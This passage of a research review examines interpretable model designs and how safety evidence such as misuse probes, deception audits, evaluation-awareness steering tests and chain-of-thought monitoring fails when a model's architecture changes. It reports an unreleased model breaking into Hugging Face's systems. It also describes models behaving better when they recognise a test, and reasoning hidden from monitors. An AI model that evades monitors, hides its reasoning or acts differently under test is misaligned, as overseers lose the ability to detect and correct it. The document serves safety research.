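Drori found that a pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. In one test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name to select the opposite pronoun.

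On prompts where both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it was not relying on that shortcut. But many of the circuits from the 77 successful pruning runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on these prompts. Pruning could also find a circuit that predicted "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, a meaningless task, with over 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

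Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may make the circuits more faithful. When Drori used averages instead, the circuits grew to about 100 nodes, even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The bracket circuit is more convincing than most because it correctly predicted new errors in the unpruned model.

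In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) give evidence that does not depend on pruning. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight there had to recover at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%.

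On new text, 9.6% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model reliably passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and training text. In one of Gao and colleagues' code models, 15% did. Single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which makes it harder for them to pass reliably, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Sparse training therefore seems to make weights easier to explain, though most of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description.

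### Bridges to existing models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one that already existed. They trained the two models' activations to correspond, using a pair of maps called a bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer. The encoder $f_\ell$ converts the dense model's residual vector to the sparse model's, and the decoder $g_\ell$ converts it back:

$$f_\ell(h_\ell^{\text{dense}}) \approx h_\ell^{\text{sparse}}, \qquad g_\ell(h_\ell^{\text{sparse}}) \approx h_\ell^{\text{dense}}.$$

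They also trained the sparse model so that a forward pass could start in one model and finish in the other, through a bridge, with nearly the same predictions.

In a four-layer model, changing the sparse model's signal for a double quote to the signal for a single quote, then sending that change through the bridge, made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

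Each edit is in effect a steering vector found using a sparse model. Its success shows that the dense model responds to that direction, but not that it uses the same circuit as the sparse model. To test whether it does, a researcher could predict a new failure from the sparse circuit, as with the long lists, and look for it in the bridged dense model.

### MoE-X and Monet

Mixture-of-experts models can provide a wide network with few active neurons using less compute. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, which is designed to make those neurons easier to interpret. It uses ReLU neurons, whose outputs are often exactly zero, and a router that tends to select experts with few active neurons.

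Counting the active neurons directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the count. Suppose that the inputs to the $D$ neurons of expert $j$ are roughly normally distributed, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The expected number of active neurons is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The router calculates $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the token's vector and summary statistics of the expert's weights. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of 0 predicts 1,024 active neurons and a ratio of −1 predicts 325, so the router would prefer the second.

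Yang and colleagues first tested the design on written records of chess games, where what a neuron may represent can be checked against the known state of the board. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, averaged over properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

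| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary router, ReLU experts | Not reported | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary MoE model achieves nearly all of the improvement in coverage, and ReLU neurons account for most of the further improvement in reconstruction. The special router adds only about 0.01 to each score. The MoE models have four times as many neurons in each layer as the dense one. In separate tests, Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense model improved coverage too, so the MoE models' advantage over the dense model may come largely from width.

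On web text, the small version of MoE-X had a worse perplexity than an ordinary MoE model (19.4 compared with 18.4), but the medium version had a better one than its ordinary counterpart (14.8 compared with 15.4). A language model could use descriptions of the small version's neurons about as accurately as descriptions of SAE latents from GPT-2 Small. MoE-X has the advantage that its neurons are part of the model, whereas substituting the SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2's perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6.

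Monet builds a form of dictionary learning into the training of an MoE model with many small experts. It predicted chess moves slightly better than the other models in the table, but its neurons were less readable than the dense model's. Yang and colleagues suspect that its routing method, which identifies each expert by a pair of keys, is the cause. In the usual version of this method, an expert's score is the sum of its two key scores. The scores of experts A1 and B2 therefore always have the same total as those of A2 and B1, so the router can't rank both A1 and B2 above both of the others, even if a token needs those two. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and one chess benchmark is not enough to dismiss Monet.

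### Mixture of Wide Experts

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, changed where the experts write. In an ordinary MoE layer, all the selected experts add to the same entries of the residual stream. In their design, each expert reads the whole vector but can write only to its own entries. If expert $e$ owns the entries $S_e$, the layer's output there is

$$y_{S_e} = \begin{cases} g_e(x)\,u_e(x) & \text{if the router selects } e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

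The paper's largest model has 768 experts per layer, each with eight neurons and a single number as output. The router selects 38 experts for each token.

To measure readability, a language model described each entry of the layer's output from the passages where it was largest, then rated how well the description fitted new passages. A vague description can fit almost anything, so the researchers also rated the same passages against another entry's description. If $r$ is the score for the correct description and $q$ the score for the borrowed one, then

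$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}.$$

| Model and what the descriptions cover | Loss on new text | Correct description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, output entries | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary MoE, output entries | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Wide experts, output entries | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| Dense, SAE latents | 2.452 | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

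The correct descriptions fit about equally well in every row. The wide experts score higher because their descriptions are more distinct from one another. Rotating the output at random lowered the wide experts' specificity to 0.384 but barely affected the other two models, so their readability is a property of the individual entries. However, this readability applies to one layer's output at a time. Every layer writes to the same 768 entries of the residual stream, and attention can mix them again. The scores also come from only one trained model of each kind.

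The ordinary MoE model's low score is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that expert neurons are fairly monosemantic. They studied the neurons inside each expert, whereas these scores describe the sum of the experts' outputs. An expert could have monosemantic neurons and still add its output to entries in that sum that other experts use for something else.

Mankash and colleagues also tried steering towards refusal by changing only seven entries across the wide-expert model's layers. The edit changed the next word to one that begins a refusal for all 100 requests about building explosives, while a similar edit to the dense model had no effect. This shows that the wide-expert model stores this behaviour more compactly. The dense model may still be easy to steer with an ordinary steering vector, which changes every entry. The test stopped after one word, so it is unclear whether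 the wide-expert model would have gone on to refuse.

### Do dense layers already contain experts?

These designs all add sparsity, but Boix-Adsera (2025) argues in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* that the feed-forward layers of dense models already compute approximately like mixtures of experts.

The argument starts from the idea behind SAEs, that each activation combines a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $A$, and that the dictionary directions $v_i$ have length one and are nearly perpendicular. If only the directions in $\mathcal{T}$ are present in $x$, then

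$$Ax \approx \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} A v_i\,(v_i\cdot x).$$

Each term needs only one neuron, which could be an expert, so experts for directions absent from the input need not run. Boix-Adsera proves a version of this result for linear functions and some nonlinear ones. But he also proves that if the inputs are normally distributed with no preferred directions, then to closely approximate even a layer that returns its input unchanged, a sparse mixture must either activate at least half as many neurons as the input has dimensions or have an enormous number of possible expert combinations.

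He tested the idea by training mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts to copy the middle feed-forward layer of three small dense models. In some cases, the mixture was as accurate as an ordinary small network with eight times as many active neurons. When he replaced the real activations with normally distributed ones with the same mean and covariance, the advantage nearly disappeared. This is good evidence that the structure of the activations makes the sparse copy possible.

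If the hypothesis is right, moving from a dense model to an MoE model may change the underlying computation less than one would expect from the difference in architecture. Findings about which concepts a layer combines would then be more likely to transfer. Probes and SAEs trained on the dense model still might not transfer, because the MoE model could represent the same concepts along different directions.

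But the experiments are far from showing that a dense model and a real MoE model use the same experts. The copies have far more experts than the original layers have neurons, and nobody has checked what those experts represent. A mixture of single-neuron experts also closely resembles a transcoder, so its success partly repeats the known result that transcoders can approximate feed-forward layers. The largest of the three models has 410 million parameters. Boix-Adsera also copied one layer at a time and didn't test the copy inside the model.

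Arora, Wu and colleagues found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits made of ordinary feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. This weakens the case for accepting large drawbacks in order to train sparse models, although a circuit with few neurons is still hard to read if each neuron has several meanings.

### What readability costs

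The table includes a different kind of readable model, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it with a layer of labelled concepts just before the output (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

| Design | Largest model described | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model |
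| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | Perplexity from 4% lower to 9% higher than an ordinary MoE model, depending on model size and test text |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274 million parameters | Perplexity 22% higher than an ordinary MoE model |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Average benchmark score within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute |

Mankash and colleagues emphasise that their model predicted text slightly better than a dense model that uses the same computation per token. But it did clearly worse than an ordinary MoE model, which is probably what a developer choosing an efficient design in 2026 would compare it with. The MoE model has 33% more parameters and uses 3% more computation, which may explain some of the difference.

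Sparsity adopted for efficiency also makes models somewhat easier to read. The chess and probing results suggest that neurons are clearer in the experts of ordinary mixture-of-experts models than in dense layers, though neither result fully separates the effect of routing from that of extra width. But ordinary routing does not simplify the connections between neurons. The four main components of the quotation circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, while a single neuron in Qwen3-30B-A3B has more than 4,000, because it reads from and writes to all 2,048 entries of the residual stream. Circuits in such a model will therefore be much harder to trace, even if each neuron has one meaning.

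### Whether readable models can keep up

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. GPUs are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the units that multiply dense blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the general-purpose units that handle scattered weights. Better software would help, but even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge.

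The behaviours that matter for safety may also be too complicated for this approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), asked how the approach could scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviours would produce enormous circuits, and that some may have no simple description.

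There is better evidence that other readable designs can scale. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of training compute. The layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance scaled, and the concepts became clearer as the models grew. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model with highly monosemantic neurons and reports that a moderate increase in width can offset the loss from allowing very few active neurons in each feed-forward layer.

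Steerling-8B avoids much of the difficulty by explaining only the last step of its computation. Its final layer splits each prediction exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder, but an ordinary dense transformer computes how strongly each concept applies. A user can therefore see which concepts affected an answer, but not why the model activated them.

Readable models could be useful even if they never match the leading ones. Gao and colleagues propose building sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and looking for circuits that recur in larger dense models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow behaviour, such as deception or refusal, instead of on everything the dense model can do. This would take much less compute, but the developer would need to show that the two models work in the same way on the inputs that matter. So far, the only direct evidence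 that bridged models can work in the same way is the two edits to a four-layer model.

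## What safety evidence survives a change of architecture

When a developer replaces a model, most of the existing safety evidence describes the old one. One case of this problem is using an interpretable model to argue that a different model is safe.

Such evidence can be organised into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. If some of the evidence comes from an older model, the argument also depends on the premise that the new model resembles the old one in whatever respect that evidence concerns, and this premise needs its own evidence.

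### How developers use evidence from inside a model

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached, partly because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This new complexity is also a reason to be careful with evidence from an earlier model.

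OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company handles a model during research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. Such a review should catch a probe that no longer works if someone has tested the probe on the new model.

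OpenAI already uses evidence from inside its models to monitor them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company runs classifiers on the activations for every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the compute, for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule came after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

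In its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious situations. This made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some tests, according to the system card (2025).

### A dense model and its hybrid successor

Suppose a developer wants to replace a dense model with a hybrid that has three recurrent layers for every attention layer and runs eight of 256 experts for each token. The developer trains the new model from scratch on newer data. The safety case for the old model used five kinds of evidence.

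| Evidence about the old model | What the developer can reuse | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse probe | Labelled prompts, probe design | Choice of layer, training, threshold |
| SAE audit that found no deception feature | Search procedure, test prompts | SAE, labels, search |
| Steering test for evaluation awareness | Prompt pairs, test scenarios | Vector, layer, strength, test runs |
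| Traced circuit | The algorithm it suggests | The tracing |
| Behavioural tests | Tasks, scoring rules | Every run |

### Retraining breaks probes even when the design stays the same

The old probe would almost certainly fail on the new model, but this alone says nothing about experts or recurrence. Let $R$ be a rotation of the residual stream. If the stream holds $Rh$ instead of $h$, and every matrix $W$ that reads it becomes $WR^{\top}$, then

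$$(WR^{\top})(Rh) = Wh,$$

so the model computes the same outputs (normalisation may need small adjustments). Training therefore has little reason to give two models the same axes, even if they have the same design and learn from the same data. The old probe would compute $w\cdot(Rh)$ instead of $w\cdot h$. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and a randomly rotated copy of it is typically about 1/64, so the probe would pick up almost nothing of the concept.

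To isolate the effect of the architecture, a researcher needs a third model that has the old architecture but comes from a new training run. The percentages of missed attacks in this table are made up.

| Model | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Old dense model | 10 | 10 |
| Same dense design, trained again | 98 | 11 |
| Hybrid MoE successor | 98 | 14 |

The old probe fails equally badly on both new models, so retraining is enough to explain the failure. The best estimate of the architecture's effect is the three-point difference between the new probes. This estimate assumes that the two new models were trained on the same data with similar budgets.

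Few developers would pay for a second frontier training run just to make this comparison, but researchers could make it with small models or by converting a trained model, as in the test proposed for SpikingBrain. Duan's results for rounded weights showed that smaller changes need checking too.

A developer can sometimes translate an old probe instead of training a new one. If the same text gives activations $h^{\text{old}}$ and $h^{\text{new}}$, and a linear map $P$ satisfies $h^{\text{old}} \approx P h^{\text{new}}$, then

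$$w\cdot h^{\text{old}} \approx w\cdot(Ph^{\text{new}}) = (P^{\top}w)\cdot h^{\text{new}}.$$

The translated probe is $P^{\top}w$. Fitting $P$ needs no labelled attacks, which helps if the original examples are secret or lost. But the fit depends mostly on ordinary text, so it may be poor on attacks. Pairing the activations is also harder if the two models split text into different tokens.

### The misuse probe

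Training a new probe on the hybrid is routine and would probably work, judging by probes on Gemini and other MoE models. The greater danger is that someone keeps the old probe and adjusts only its threshold.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that the original probe catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary prompts. It then flags 1.09% of all prompts. Suppose also that the probe's scores on the new model are unrelated to misuse. If the developer resets the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of ordinary prompts, it will also flag about 1% of attacks, and so 1.00% of all prompts. The alert rate has hardly changed, so the developer would need to test the probe on labelled attacks to discover that it now misses about 99% of them.

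OpenAI's monitoring of reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model changes during monitoring. A classifier trained at the start of a run may be less accurate by the end, so the developer should test it on new checkpoints during the run. The inputs may also change, since a more capable successor is likely to get longer and more complicated tasks. Barez and colleagues note that monitoring methods and steering vectors can get much worse when the inputs differ from those used to develop them.

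### The audit that found no deception feature

A negative result is much harder to reuse than a working probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simplified stand-in for part of the model, so, as Barez and colleagues point out, a deception mechanism can be absent from the SAE but present in the model. An audit that finds no such mechanism in the SAE is therefore limited evidence about the model it was trained on and almost no evidence about a model with a new architecture.

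Running the audit again gives useful evidence only if the audit would probably have found deception had it been there. Let $p$ be the probability of a deception mechanism before the audit, and let $s$ be the probability that the audit finds one if it exists. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.10$ and $s = 0.6$, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.3%. If the SAE works less well on the hybrid and $s$ falls to 0.2, a clean result lowers it only to 8.2%. In both cases, the auditors would report that the search found no deception feature.

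The developer can estimate $s$ by training copies of the new model to hide a known goal and checking how many the audit catches. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models of roughly this kind. The estimate would probably be too high, because deliberately trained deception may be easier to find than deception that arises on its own.

An audit of the hybrid also has to cover more places. An SAE on the residual stream can detect what a recurrent layer adds at the current token, but not what the layer stores in its state for later tokens. In experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, instructions about language depended mostly on that state. An instruction to behave differently after some trigger might also depend on it, but nobody has tested this.

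### The steering test for evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. To check, the developer computes a vector from prompts that look like tests and prompts that look real. Subtracting the vector should make the model treat a test as real. If the model then misbehaves more, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

But the model will also appear to pass if the vector does nothing, because its behaviour will not change. The test therefore needs a separate measure of whether steering worked, such as how often the model's reasoning mentions a test. The figures below are made up.

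| Result on the new model | Mentions a test | Misbehaves | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 2% | Starting point |
| Steering, case A | 39% | 2% | The vector failed, so the test is uninformative |
| Steering, case B | 5% | 2% | Reassuring |
| Steering, case C | 5% | 15% | Awareness was hiding misbehaviour |

The misbehaviour column alone does not distinguish case A from case B. An old vector would probably produce case A, but a new vector applied at the wrong layer or strength might too.

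In an MoE model, steering can also change which experts run, which could raise or lower misbehaviour without affecting awareness. Steering with a random vector of the same length is a useful control. The developer could also repeat the test with the routing held fixed, as in RARE. If the result changes, rerouting contributed to the original result.

### The traced circuit

A circuit consists of specific components, and many of them will have no counterpart in the successor model. For example, a recurrent layer that carries a name forward may have replaced an attention head that copied the name from an earlier token. Looking for the original component by its layer number would be pointless, but a patching experiment at that layer will still return a number, which a careless researcher could mistake for evidence that the circuit survived.

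The algorithm behind the circuit is more likely to carry over. Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions for checking whether a simplified model matches the original, and the same method could test whether a model with a new architecture uses the old circuit's algorithm. The researcher first describes the circuit as steps with named intermediate results. They then look for each result in the new model, swap it between two runs, and check whether the output changes as it would if the model used that algorithm.

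Kale and colleagues swapped "Alice" between stories in dense and hybrid models. The models took comparable steps to answer the question, although different kinds of layer carried them out. A successful swap doesn't rule out other routes to the same answer, so for a safety case, the developer should also report how much of the behaviour disappears when the proposed circuit is disabled.

### Behavioural tests

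Behavioural tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the tests themselves are the easiest part of the safety evidence to reuse on a new architecture. One of OpenAI's tests replays records of work done with Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how a new model tends to behave, whatever its architecture. But records from older models may contain few of the situations that a more capable model's actions would lead to.

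The results do not carry over. If a model never misbehaves in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The upper limit on the misbehavior rate is 0.1% after 3,000 clean runs on the old model, but about 3% after 100 clean runs on the new one. At 3%, a service that handles a million sessions a day could have up to 30,000 in which the model misbehaves. Combining the two sets of runs would bring the limit back to 0.1%, but only by assuming that both models misbehave equally often, which is what the new runs were supposed to test.

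A test can also fail because the new model detects that it is being tested, or because the old tasks have become too easy to be informative. In some MoE systems, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from each batch, so a model's answer to one prompt can depend on the other prompts in the batch. The developer should therefore run the tests with the same serving software, precision and number of active experts that users will get.

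### What the EU Code of Practice allows

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The code's chapter on the most advanced models, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, has rules about relying on a similar model.

The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model", which means meeting three conditions. It must have been on the market before the Code was published, or have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must know enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards; under the Code, developers are presumed to know this about models they made themselves. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

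A newer model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

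Neither definition requires the two models to have the same architecture. The developer has to understand the reference model's architecture, but a hybrid MoE model can still qualify with a dense model as its reference.

The benchmark condition would exclude many successors, since developers usually replace a model with a more capable one. The difficult case is a hybrid that is about as capable as the old model but cheaper to run. If it meets the conditions for a given risk, the developer no longer needs independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates.

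The word "known" creates a loophole. A misuse probe is a safeguard, so a probe that the developer knows has stopped working would count against the new model. But if nobody has tested the probe, there is no known difference. The Code limits this loophole by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty, and its evaluation rules require developers to test whether their safeguards work. It also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk. A cautious developer would conclude that it has to retest the probe, but the Code would be clearer if it required developers to test every reused safeguard on the new model.

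The talk *The EU Code of Practice* explains the clause with an easier case, in which a developer releases three models from one family, shows that the most capable one is safe, and applies similar safeguards to another. The clause makes more sense there because such models probably share much of their design and training. Even so, a probe trained on one model would need retraining to work on another.

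Other rules address architecture indirectly. Developers must keep a detailed description of each model's architecture for the regulator, the EU's AI Office. They must also report on novel architectures that materially improve efficiency or capabilities. By late 2026, a switch to MoE is probably too common to count as novel. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because new evidence undermines its audit, developers have six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment they skipped.

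### Should interpretability methods be independent of architecture?

Even though so much has to be redone for a new architecture, some researchers would choose a method that works better on today's models over one that works on any design. They argue that the hardest step is to understand any model that can write fluent language, from about GPT-2 upwards. Nobody knows how to write such a program by hand or how GPT-2 does it. Once researchers understand one such model, a second should be much easier, even with a different design. These researchers still welcome methods that work across architectures, and see this as perhaps a sign that a method is sound.

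The claim that the first model is the hardest to interpret seems right. Researchers can still describe circuits completely only for small tasks, such as closing a quotation mark, and they are far from explaining everything GPT-2 does.

It is harder to judge whether a second architecture would be much easier to understand, because nobody has finished understanding the first. Researchers had most of the usual interpretability tools working on Mamba within about a year of its release, which is encouraging. But this shows only that the tools transfer quickly, and the argument is about understanding the models.

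Even if both claims are true, an explanation can come too late to be used as safety evidence. Suppose the first full explanation takes ten years, the second takes one, and developers change their designs every six months. The second explanation is ten times faster, but developers will have changed the design twice by the time it is finished. Someone who expects interpretability to contribute mainly to basic science can accept that delay, but a developer who needs evidence before a release cannot.

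One reply to the argument is that language models like today's may not lead to the most powerful future systems. Methods tied closely to them would then give a good understanding only of systems weaker than those people worry about most. MoE and hybrid models are a mild test of this worry, because they keep the residual stream and still predict one token at a time. Diffusion language models are a bigger change, because they fill in many positions at once over repeated passes. Barez and colleagues explain that methods that measure next-token prediction therefore do not apply to them directly.

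Alternatively, the world may need only one interpretable model at each level of capability, as long as there is a strong enough case for using it. Developers could then choose an architecture for its interpretability, but few would voluntarily pay for the extra compute that weight-sparse models need.

### How similar are models with different architectures?

A third reply is that models trained on the same data may learn similar algorithms whatever their design. If so, a method that works on several architectures is more likely to be detecting the algorithm than some detail of how one architecture implements it.

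Claims about similarity depend on how researchers measure it. A common measure is centred kernel alignment. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations for the same inputs, with the averages removed, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}.$$

If one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, so that $Y = XR$, the score is exactly 1, even though that same rotation made the old probe useless. A high score can be evidence that a finding, such as which inputs a model represents similarly, will transfer, but it isn't evidence that a probe, SAE or vector will.

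Direct comparisons between architectures have found many similarities. *Towards Universality* used SAEs to compare a transformer with a Mamba model and found that most of their features were similar. The circuits for continuing a repeated sequence also had a similar structure, except that Mamba wrote information about a token into its state one position late. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift in the Mamba circuit they studied.

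Chaudhari and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare the dense and MoE models and found that most latents were shared, though the method may exaggerate the overlap. Barez and colleagues describe early theoretical results suggesting that some findings about transformers reflect more general properties of neural networks.

The differences are mostly in which component does what, as Sharma and colleagues found for factual recall in Mamba. So a finding like "the model identifies the person before the place" is more likely to survive than one like "this layer stores the fact". But this evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and none of these comparisons covers deception or evaluation awareness. The argument from shared data is also weaker for such behaviours, because they may depend heavily on later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers often change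 between releases.

### When the reasoning is no longer in words

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. Developers monitor it, which is easier when a model writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists more of this monitoring among the company's new safeguards. By November, OpenAI was also assessing how easy its models are to monitor, during training and before release.

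In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that a change of architecture could remove the safeguard of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only through a token the model has written. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through text, though the text may be incomplete or misleading. A model that fed its last internal vector back in as the next input could reason at length without writing anything. With 48 layers and 1,000 such rounds, it could apply 48,000 layers in sequence before producing a readable word.

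The recurrent layers in a Mamba hybrid do not have this effect by themselves. Each layer's state passes only to the same layer at the next token, so a result from a late layer can still reach an early layer only through text. Repeating layers, as GLM-5.4 does, is a small step in that direction because it allows 36% more computation between written tokens.

The EU Code lists a less readable chain of thought among its examples of information developers should report, because it affects how well safeguards work. Less readable reasoning would also affect other evidence in the safety case, such as the steering test, in which the developer counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test. If the successor reasoned in hidden states, that count would fall to zero whether or not the model recognised the test.
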